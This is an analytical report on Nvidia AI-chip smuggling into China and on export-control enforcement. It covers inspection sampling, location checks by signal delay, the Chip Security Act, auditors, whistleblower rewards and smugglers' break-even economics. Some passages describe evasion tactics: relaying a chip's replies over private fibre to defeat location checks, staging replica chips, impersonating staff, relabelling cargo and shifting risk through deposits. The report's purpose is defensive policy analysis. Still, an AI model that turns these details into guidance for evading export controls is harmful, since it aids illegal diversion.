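Meanwhile, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025, five months after Nvidia's ban, according to Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg examined and News Made Clear cites. At the average price of Megaspeed's earlier imports, the chips would be worth about $600 million, two and a half times BIS's budget for 2026. The records don't identify the supplier, and the imports may have been lawful. Commerce had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacements after the ban, but those shipments seem unlikely to explain so many chips.

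BIS could have required a licence for such shipments by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which takes much less proof than a prosecution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Commerce in November 2026 for being slow to do this. *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reports that by 3 December the US had listed Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, and that the data-centre company DayOne had cut ties with it. The listing came about a year and a half after Nvidia's own ban. Investigators sometimes hold back from listing a company to avoid alerting it, but American agents had already visited Megaspeed in June 2025.

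As in the Super Micro case, delay also gave the trade time to grow. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $140 million a month between its founding and November 2025, though purchases were probably uneven. At that rate, each extra year before the authorities act lets through about $1.7 billion of hardware. Shortening the time between suspicion and a sales ban from 24 months to six would reduce the amount imported in that period by three-quarters, even if the chance of detection and the size of the penalty stayed the same. The benefit would be smaller if the company ordered through others, as Shao and Super Micro's co-founder allegedly did.

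### Whether agents would pay for themselves

Kessler's testimony offers some support for the claim that more agents would pay for themselves in fines. He told the committee that BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The 2025 total is 2.7 times the enforcement unit's 2026 budget, while the 2024 total is only 13 per cent of it.

The requested expansion would cost $179 million a year for 370 extra positions, or about $484,000 each. To recover that from fines, BIS would need about two more penalties a year the size of Cadence's $95 million one, or another Applied Materials case every 17 months. Whether fines cover the expansion therefore depends on a few large settlements, and new agents might find none in a given year. Such cases may also be limited in number, since a large company that has paid a fine, or watched a competitor pay one, has a strong reason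 to improve its compliance.

The third settlement Kessler listed, for $36 million with Bosch over micro-electronics and automotive software, didn't concern AI accelerators either. An agent who breaks up a front company with no assets may collect no fine, and fines would also fall if deterrence worked. If Congress judged BIS by its fines, the bureau would have a reason to pursue solvent American manufacturers and neglect the brokers who move the chips.

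A better case for the agents is the hardware they keep out of China. At $18,000 per H100-equivalent, $179 million buys about 10,000 of them, or 2 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled in 2025. The Super Micro defendants allegedly shipped almost three times that value in a few weeks, so stopping one such run every three years would be enough to justify the agents' cost. This assumes that keeping a server out of China is worth at least the server's price to the United States, as the export controls seem to imply. If smugglers replaced half of the lost servers through other routes, the agents would have to stop twice as many.

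## Ways to raise the chance of detection

Extra agents can stop a shipment only if somebody notices something is wrong. BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year on buyers of all kinds of controlled goods, and probably very few of those concern AI chips, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department audit found officials weren't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. Because BIS has too few people, most proposals for improving detection give part of the work to chip makers, private auditors or insiders.

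### Inspecting a sample of the chips

An inspector who visits a data centre with 20,000 chips doesn't need to examine them all. Suppose a share d of the chips is missing, and the inspector picks n serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each check has a chance of 1 − d of finding the chip in its place, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − d)^n

| Share missing | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
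|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 37% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last row shows the share of Megaspeed's chips that Nvidia's auditors couldn't find. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre, so 300 are enough to detect that 1 per cent of the chips are missing, whether there should be 20,000 or 200,000. A company that forwards most of the chips it buys would fail almost any honest inspection.

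One missing chip doesn't prove smuggling, because chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, an inspector who checked 300 chips against a year-old list would find at least one missing about 74 per cent of the time, even if the owner were honest. Inspectors therefore need an up-to-date inventory. BIS already requires one, with reports twice a year, from foreign data centres that it has approved to receive chips without individual licences. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend the requirement to other buyers.

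The formula also assumes that the inspector can tell a real chip from a replica like those allegedly staged in the Super Micro case. If an inspector recognises a replica with probability q, the chance of finding a gap falls to 1 − (1 − dq)^n. With 1 per cent of the chips replaced by replicas and an inspector who recognises one replica in ten, 300 checks find a gap 26 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent. An inspector who only reads stickers has a q close to zero, so checking more chips barely helps.

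A running chip is harder to fake than a sticker, because each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that can prove its identity. Avellar and Grunewald also advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who meets them against names submitted in advance, because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm.

Advance notice also weakens inspections, since an owner with two sites could move chips to whichever one the inspector is about to visit. Rehman (2026), a critic who admits to having no legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions "periodic" audits rather than random ones. That wording allows surprise visits but doesn't require them.

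Inspecting a data centre by live video costs less than visiting it. The inspector can direct an employee with a camera to a particular rack, or ask them to film a code written on paper to show that the video isn't a recording. But AI can now generate fake video in real time, and Avellar and Grunewald rate video as less effective than a visit. They point to Iraq, where international nuclear inspectors relied heavily on visits to individual facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. Similarly, inspecting the data centres that buyers declare won't reveal the ones they hide.

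### Asking for a chip back

BIS could have chips sent in for examination instead of visiting them. It would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would examine and return it. The mathematics of sampling is the same as for visits, but staff would have time to test the chip properly, and the owner couldn't pass off a rack of empty boxes or coach the employees who meet the inspector.

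Avellar and Grunewald think the burden on owners would be small. At the rate the supercomputing centre recorded, the owner of 100,000 chips would replace roughly 450 a year anyway, and taking 300 would add to that number. BIS could also lend replacements. The agency would have to train embassy staff, set up secure storage and create a register of who owns each chip, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

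An owner could cheat by moving a missing chip's serial number to another chip, but testing the cryptographic key should expose this. The deadline is a weaker safeguard because a smuggler could fly the chip back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours, though a customer would first have to agree to take a working chip out of a server and return it. No government yet uses return requests to enforce export controls. BIS could probably make them a condition of the licences that exporters have needed for Southeast Asia since November 2026, but it would still have little hold over companies that bought their chips earlier or second-hand.

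### Locating a chip by the delay of a signal

Visits and return requests sample a few chips at a time, while a location check could cover every chip that is online. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back, each millisecond of delay allows for at most about 100 kilometres of distance:

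greatest possible distance = 100 km × delay in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in the Malaysian state of Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip signs its reply with its cryptographic key, so another machine can't answer for it.

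A slow reply proves much less. A chip in Johor on a congested network might also take 30 milliseconds, so the method can confirm that a chip is near a landmark but can't show that it is in China. Delays also vary from one message to the next, and whoever runs the check has to accept the slowest honest replies. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) explains that smugglers can exploit this slack. Suppose honest replies from a data centre in Hanoi take between 2 and 12 milliseconds, and the landmark accepts anything up to 12. A smuggler who links the data centre to a distant chip by fast private fibre could hide the chip up to 1,000 kilometres away, and Shenzhen is less than 900 kilometres from Hanoi.

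A dense network of landmarks near the riskiest countries would reduce the slack. More radically, Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package and putting a private 5G cell at each approved site. In their simulations, the delays of honest replies varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every attempt to relay the signal from 300 kilometres away. But chip makers would have to redesign their products, and nobody has built the system.

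Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the ordinary version of location verification would cost under $1 million in software development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. For a million chips, the running cost would be at most $12.50 per chip a year. Nvidia or another chip maker would run the system. Engineers have already built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version.

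Chips have to be online to reply, so the method can't locate those in a warehouse or in transit, and buyers in China could keep smuggled servers off the internet. The verifier would then have to treat missing replies as a warning sign, which requires a list of the chips that should be replying. BIS could, for example, require every new chip to report from its approved address within a month of delivery and block further sales to buyers whose chips don't report. A front company might still divert its first month of orders, but it probably couldn't continue for two years.

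In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country a chip is in. Customers chose whether to use it, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that an operator who installs such software can also disable or remove it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Even if a smuggler deleted the software, Nvidia would see that the chips had stopped reporting, and under BIS's knowledge standard it would probably then have a duty to find out why.

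### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would turn some of these methods into legal requirements. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sold abroad. Commerce could choose on-site audits or another mechanism instead of location checks, so it wouldn't have to impose an unworkable technology, but it could choose a weak one.

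The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism. Commerce would now also have two years to study stronger mechanisms, then up to two more to require them if it wished. Rehman points out that the stronger mechanisms might not take effect until about four years after the bill became law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing, but his account fits the technology that Nvidia is developing. The association's doubts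 are more justified for a smuggler with private fibre than for an ordinary reseller.

Privacy seems a smaller problem than trust. The landmark's messages are empty, so they reveal roughly where a chip is but nothing about what it is computing. Foreign buyers may still fear that a channel for locating chips could later be used to switch the chips off. Chinese regulators raised this suspicion about the H20 in 2025, and some proposals would give buyers reason for it. Foster plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and the 5G system would stop a chip from computing if it failed its checks. Customers might accept a location check more readily if Congress clearly separated it from remote shutdown.

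In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, so neither is mainly about detection.

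Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the three bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval they needed, but Congress hadn't yet released the final text. President Trump would find it hard to veto a bill that funds the military. The head of an AI security advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

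### Private auditors and customer checks

Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit private auditors, such as the large accountancy firms or testing companies like SGS and Bureau Veritas, and require importers of certain goods to hire one. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan and penalise firms that didn't follow it. The auditors would visit data centres at random and report any sign of diversion.

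About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, according to the proposal. That would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. The 840 inspections a year would be more than half the number BIS now carries out for all controlled goods. A BIS team of three could set up the programme in two to five months, and 6 to 14 people could run it, though Grunewald calls these staffing figures highly uncertain.

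The 95 per cent figure depends on chips being concentrated in large data centres. If auditors choose sites afresh each month, they have to visit sites holding about 39 per cent of all chips each time, since 1 − 0.61^6 is about 0.95. Seventy visits can cover those 390,000 chips only if the sites visited hold about 5,600 each on average. The auditors would seldom visit a front company with a few dozen servers, so the plan would detect smuggling through a large company like Megaspeed more reliably than smuggling through a network of small buyers.

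Audits would also usually find a diversion only after the buyer had paid. An audit within six months could easily have come too late to stop the diversion of the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case. But an honest audit six months after Company-1's first orders might have prevented most of its later ones.

Importers would choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who finds too much may lose customers. Chang allegedly used a "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case. Auditors accredited by BIS would risk losing their accreditation for lax checks, and BIS could go further by assigning auditors to importers itself. No accreditation system exists yet, but Grunewald suggests creating one either through a licence exception, so that a buyer who accepts an approved auditor needs no individual licence, or by making approved audits a condition of ordinary licences. Such a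 condition became more practical in November 2026, when most exports of these chips to Malaysia began to need a licence.

Customer checks take place before the sale, so they can prevent a diversion. Exporters already collect basic company information. Avellar and Grunewald propose that, in high-risk cases, exporters also identify the customer's real owners, directors and data-centre addresses, and use commercial software to look for links to blacklisted firms. Accredited auditors would confirm that the exporter had done this. BIS could then compare the reports filed on customers with shipping records and look for large customers with no report.

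Customer checks won't expose a new shell company with a clean record, and a smuggler can buy an established firm whose business would explain a large order. Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced checks as moderately effective, but they rate simply comparing a customer's order with its line of business as weak. Still, both methods work without access to the customer's premises and should stop careless smugglers.

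Auditors could also examine cloud companies. Since November 2026, a data centre's licence requirement has depended on how much computing power it provides to companies based in China. Allocation logs and bills would show how many chips each customer was using at once. A customer could spread its work among unconnected providers and stay below the limit at each, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

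### Paying insiders to report

Rewarding whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection, because a smuggler's colleagues already know what inspectors have to discover. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protect them from retaliation. It is not among the three bills that lawmakers have backed for inclusion in the defence bill.

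The whistleblower programme proposed in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) is modelled on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Grunewald reports that the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since Congress created its programme in 2010. Whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 per cent of each penalty, so those payments imply penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. In one case, three insiders shared $83 million after reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, for which the firm paid $415 million.

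The SEC might have discovered some of these offences anyway, so not all of the penalties are due to the programme. Research on its wider effect is limited, but suggests that it has reduced fraud in financial reports and deterred insider trading.

Large conspiracies are vulnerable to informers for the same mathematical reason that sampling works. Suppose 20 people know about a scheme and each has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46 per cent. Doubling each person's chance raises that figure to 71 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and colleagues who trust or fear one another won't decide independently. Still, a larger scheme needs more forwarders, warehouse workers and accountants, so it runs a greater risk of betrayal. An insider may also know about a shipment before it leaves, in time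 for customs to intercept it.

Rewards work best when the offender can pay. If BIS imposed its maximum fine for $510 million of servers, the fine would be just over $1 billion and the reward between $102 million and $306 million. An employee who reported a front company with $50,000 in the bank could expect at most $15,000. Grunewald considers this the most serious drawback, since many smugglers are small foreign resellers. He notes, however, that many of the companies involved have American assets. Congress could avoid the problem by basing rewards on the value of the hardware that a report helps to intercept. At 10 per cent, a $500,000 server would earn an informer $50,000.

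The bill would fund rewards and staff from the penalties BIS collects. The inflation-adjusted median annual total since 1996 is $13 million, and 30 per cent of that is $3.9 million. In 2025 penalties came to $324 million, and 30 per cent would have been $97 million. Such uneven income could make it hard to keep permanent staff, though the fund could save money from good years.

Grunewald is less worried about people staging an offence to claim a reward, because the penalty would be larger than the reward. False reports are more likely. The SEC makes informers swear that their information is true and bans those who file frivolous reports.

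Slow investigations could make the programme fail, since few people will risk their careers for a reward that might take ten years to arrive. The programme would also send more leads to BIS's overstretched agents. Congress could instead let informers sue smugglers themselves and keep part of the proceeds, as they can when somebody defrauds the government. Such suits produced about 90 per cent of the $2.2 billion the government recovered under its main anti-fraud law in 2022. Informers could also pursue a case that Commerce officials had stalled. But a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that private suits under the anti-fraud law were unconstitutional, and the government appealed.

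## Comparing the levers on one server

Audits, location checks and informers can all raise the chance of detection. The chance needed to make smuggling unprofitable depends mainly on the price in China and the penalty. The example of one eight-chip B300 server shows how much each matters.

Suppose a smuggler buys the server for $550,000, the US price Caijing gives, and spends $50,000 on the route. The penalty is $1.1 million, the maximum civil fine on a $550,000 sale. He sells the server for $1 million, the price in spring 2026, or for $3 million, about what sellers in Shenzhen were asking in November. Assume he cares only about his average profit, keeps the whole sale price, pays any penalty in full and at once, and doesn't go to prison.

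In spring the smuggler makes $400,000 on each server he delivers. Compared with delivery, interception costs him the $1 million sale price plus the $1.1 million penalty, so he breaks even at a 19 per cent chance of interception (400,000 / 2,100,000). In November, when his profit is $2.4 million, the same calculation gives 59 per cent (2.4 million / 4.1 million). If investigators discover the sale only after delivery, he breaks even in spring at a 36 per cent chance of detection. In November his profit is more than twice the penalty, so even certain detection after delivery wouldn't deter him.

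The table shows how these thresholds move when one assumption changes. With the price gap halved, the Chinese price is $775,000 in spring and $1.775 million in November.

| Change | Interception, spring | Interception, November | Later detection, spring | Later detection, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 59% | 36% | no deterrence |
| Route cost doubled | 17% | 57% | 32% | no deterrence |
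| Penalty doubled | 12.5% | 46% | 18% | no deterrence |
| Price gap halved | 9% | 41% | 16% | no deterrence |
| Penalty doubled and gap halved | 6% | 30% | 8% | 53% |
| No penalty | 40% | 80% | no deterrence | no deterrence |

The spring figures are sensitive to the price. Traders told Caijing that quotes in April ranged from 5.5 million to 7 million yuan, and at 5.5 million the interception threshold is about 11 per cent. If the Chinese prices include 13 per cent value-added tax, the thresholds fall to 14 per cent in spring and 55 per cent in November.

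The route cost is a guess, but it hardly matters. One courier told Caijing he had brought a B300 server from Japan in March and another in April. A friend had told him they were worth 60,000 to 70,000 yuan each, so he thought 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) would be a fair cut. Smugglers may also just relabel a shipment as tea or toys (CNAS, 2025). Front companies, false leases and bribes cost more, but a smuggler who orders hundreds of servers can spread those costs over all of them.

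Halving the price gap lowers the interception threshold more than doubling the penalty does, whatever the figures. The threshold is the profit divided by the sum of the sale price and the penalty, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as halving both the profit and the sale price. Halving the gap cuts the profit by more than half, because the route still costs the same, but it cuts the sale price by less than half. It therefore gives a smaller numerator and a larger denominator than halving both would, and so a lower threshold.

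### What each change costs a smuggler today

While interception is rare, the thresholds can overstate a lever's strength. The two seizures reported in Malaysia in 2026 were worth less than 2 per cent of the apparent yearly trade. At a 2 per cent chance of interception, a smuggler in November expects to lose $82,000 per server, out of a profit of $2.4 million. Doubling that chance costs him another $82,000 and doubling the penalty costs him $22,000, while halving the price gap costs him $1.2 million.

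Doubling the chance of interception hurts the smuggler more than halving the price gap only if the chance is already above about 23 per cent in November, or 10 per cent in spring. Enforcement on the route would therefore have to become many times more effective to matter much at November's prices. Raising interception from 2 to 4 per cent might look like a success in an agency's annual report but make almost no difference to smugglers.

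### Enforcement and the price gap

A government can't directly choose a smaller price gap, and stricter enforcement tends to widen it. If smugglers compete until they expect only to break even, doubling the chance of interception from 19 to 38 per cent raises the Chinese price from $1 million to about $1.65 million. Enforcement still helps because some buyers won't pay the new price. Sales fall by 22 per cent if the elasticity of demand is −0.5, and by 53 per cent if it is −1.5.

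If the penalty is doubled instead, the price rises to about $1.26 million and sales fall by 11 or 29 per cent. On these assumptions, doubling the chance of interception reduces smuggling about twice as much as doubling the penalty.

Reports from June 2026 differ on how much enforcement contributed to the actual rise. *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Kuai Keji, attributed the rise mainly to US action against the routes through third countries. *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times' reporting by Taiwan's TechNews, emphasised strong Chinese demand.

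Legal sales are the main way to narrow the price gap without relaxing enforcement, and legal sales and enforcement support each other. Suppose the US government licensed the B300 for sale in China and took a share of the proceeds. With a 2 per cent chance of interception, smugglers could supply a server for about $635,000 and would undercut lawful sellers if the government took more than 13 per cent. A 10 per cent chance would raise the smugglers' price to about $789,000, allowing the government to take up to 30 per cent. According to Fang, President Trump has said that Washington might allow sales of Blackwell chips within two to three years, once newer hardware is out.

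### Why the November threshold is so high

Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25 per cent of smuggled chips. If that were the chance of interception, a smuggler in November would still have expected to make almost $1.4 million per server. Competition should have pushed the price down to about $1.17 million, so this risk leaves more than $1.8 million of the $3 million price unexplained.

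Scarcity probably accounts for much of the rest, because few people can get the servers. An employee of a company that helps Chinese firms buy servers told Caijing that B300s ordered through "regular channels" come in batches of at least 128, which cost about $70 million at the US price. Taiwanese prosecutors say that buyers must also be on Nvidia's approved list and sign a statement of how they will use the servers, and that the manufacturer inspects the site for orders of eight or more. Most middlemen in Shenzhen could not meet these conditions. Caijing concluded that transit companies outside mainland China made the large profits.

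These companies may not collect the full $3 million either, because several people can take a share along the way. If a transit company sells a server in Hong Kong for $1 million, its own break-even chance of interception is 19 per cent, even if somebody else later resells it in Shenzhen for $3 million.

The $3 million is also an asking price. At the September contract price of about $1.35 million after tax, the interception threshold is 31 per cent, not far above 25 per cent. Contract prices may have risen since.

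Prison could explain the difference only for a smuggler who moves a few servers. For the November threshold to fall from 59 to 25 per cent, he would have to see the punishment as equivalent to losing $6.6 million per server. The fine accounts for $1.1 million of that. Prison would have to account for the other $5.5 million, which is 11 years per server if he values a year of freedom at $500,000.

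A smuggler who can't wait months for delivery may pay far more than the assumed $550,000, and the remaining routes may have become expensive. If the purchase and the route together cost $450,000 more than assumed, the threshold is 48 per cent. It falls to 25 per cent only if they cost almost $2 million together, more than three times the assumed total.

The 25 per cent figure is also closer to a rate of later detection than a chance of interception. Epoch AI notes that detection is easier than interception, and most of the cases it counts came to light after the chips had moved. For spring, the figure is therefore better compared with the 36 per cent threshold for later detection, and it falls short. In November, no rate of later detection would be enough.

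### Smugglers with nothing to lose

For a smuggler who stays in China and has no assets elsewhere, the no-penalty thresholds apply, 40 per cent in spring and 80 per cent in November. Halving the price gap lowers them to 23 and 66 per cent, but doubling the penalty doesn't change them. He might fear the Chinese authorities more. Caijing warns that people who arrange, finance or transport smuggled servers inside China could be accomplices to smuggling under Chinese law, although Beijing has so far shown little interest in stopping the chips.

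He can also pass the risk of interception on to his customer. Suppose the buyer pays half of the $1 million as a non-refundable deposit. Interception then costs the smuggler only the other half, so his threshold rises from 40 to 80 per cent. In November a $1.5 million deposit would more than cover his costs, so he would make money even if customs seized every server. Buyers have reason to refuse such terms. Caijing reported that one buyer lost more than 8 million yuan on an order for memory chips when a middleman took the money and left Hong Kong. But a buyer desperate for servers might agree to pay part of the price early.

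### Companies with a business to lose

The calculation is very different for an established reseller in Singapore. Suppose it earns $20 million a year from Nvidia servers and would lose that income for five years if Nvidia or BIS found out that it had knowingly supplied smugglers. At a discount rate of 15 per cent, the lost income is worth about $67 million today. Selling 100 servers to a pass-through company at 10 per cent above the usual price would earn the reseller an extra $5.5 million.

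The risk of losing its supply would deter the reseller, even without a fine, if it thought the chance was above about 8 per cent. Adding a $1.1 million fine for each server would lower that threshold to 3 per cent. Neither threshold depends on the price in Shenzhen unless the reseller gets a share of it. If the reseller did the smuggling itself and collected November's full profit of $2.4 million per server, it would gain $240 million. That is more than the fines and the lost business combined, so it would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

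The number of servers matters too. If the reseller supplied 1,000 servers for an extra $55 million, losing its lawful business would be enough to deter it only if the chance of detection was above 82 per cent. Adding fines, which grow with the number of servers, lowers that threshold to about 5 per cent. A company set up to smuggle has no lawful business to lose.

Nvidia has already made some customers choose between Chinese business and its chips. Foreign cloud providers rushed to respond to its November limit on their Chinese revenue, according to Udinmwen. Nvidia can be strict while its products are scarce. Stan reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that she expected results to stay strong despite the new export rule because demand far exceeded supply. If a company loses its place in the queue, Nvidia can sell the servers to the next customer,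 but the company may have no other source.

The weakness is that the person who approves a sale may not bear the company's loss. Caijing reports that Taiwanese prosecutors allege insiders at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary helped one buyer get three batches of servers. A sales manager who earns a bonus or a bribe may accept a risk that would be foolish for the employer. Suppliers can reduce that danger by leaving approval to compliance staff who earn nothing from the order.

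### Ranking the levers

The ranking below assumes that the US government wants to limit the total computing power that reaches China, not only what smugglers bring in.

| Rank | Lever | Effect | Cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cutting off suspicious buyers | Stops later purchases, whatever the price in China | Low while other customers are waiting | Nvidia, server builders and BIS |
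| 2 | Checks before and soon after delivery | Can cost the smuggler the server or end repeat orders | Up to $12.5 million a year for location checks; about $2.5 million per million chips for audits | Chip makers, BIS and customs in transit countries |
| 3 | More investigators | Shorten the time a scheme can run | $179 million a year for the requested expansion | Congress and BIS |
| 4 | Legal sales or rental | Can remove most of the smuggler's profit | More computing power for China | The US government, and Beijing in the case of sales |
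| 5 | Heavier penalties | Small at November's prices, and none on people beyond reach | Little, apart from longer prison terms | Congress and the courts |

Heavier penalties still rank near the bottom under most assumptions, because doubling the chance of interception always costs a risk-neutral smuggler more than doubling the penalty. Penalties work better at spring prices against people American courts can reach. If investigators caught and fined a quarter of these smugglers after delivery, the smugglers would still make an average of $125,000 per server, but doubling the fine would turn that into a loss of $150,000. A risk-averse executive might respond even more strongly.

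Where legal sales rank depends most on what the government wants. If it wanted only to end smuggling, they would come first, because they can cut smuggling profits more than any other lever. They rank fourth here because the legally sold chips would probably add more computing power than they displaced. Rental abroad would rank above sales because the government can still press a foreign data centre to end the contract.

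Cutting off buyers comes first partly because BIS can do it without proving a crime. It also raises smugglers' costs most when they need an established company to place large orders. If they can set up a new front company every few months, they lose little when Nvidia or BIS blocks the old one, and checks on delivered servers would be more useful. The order of the first two levers therefore depends on how many smuggled servers pass through established companies. Large buyers account for nearly all known smuggling by value, but investigators are also more likely to notice them.
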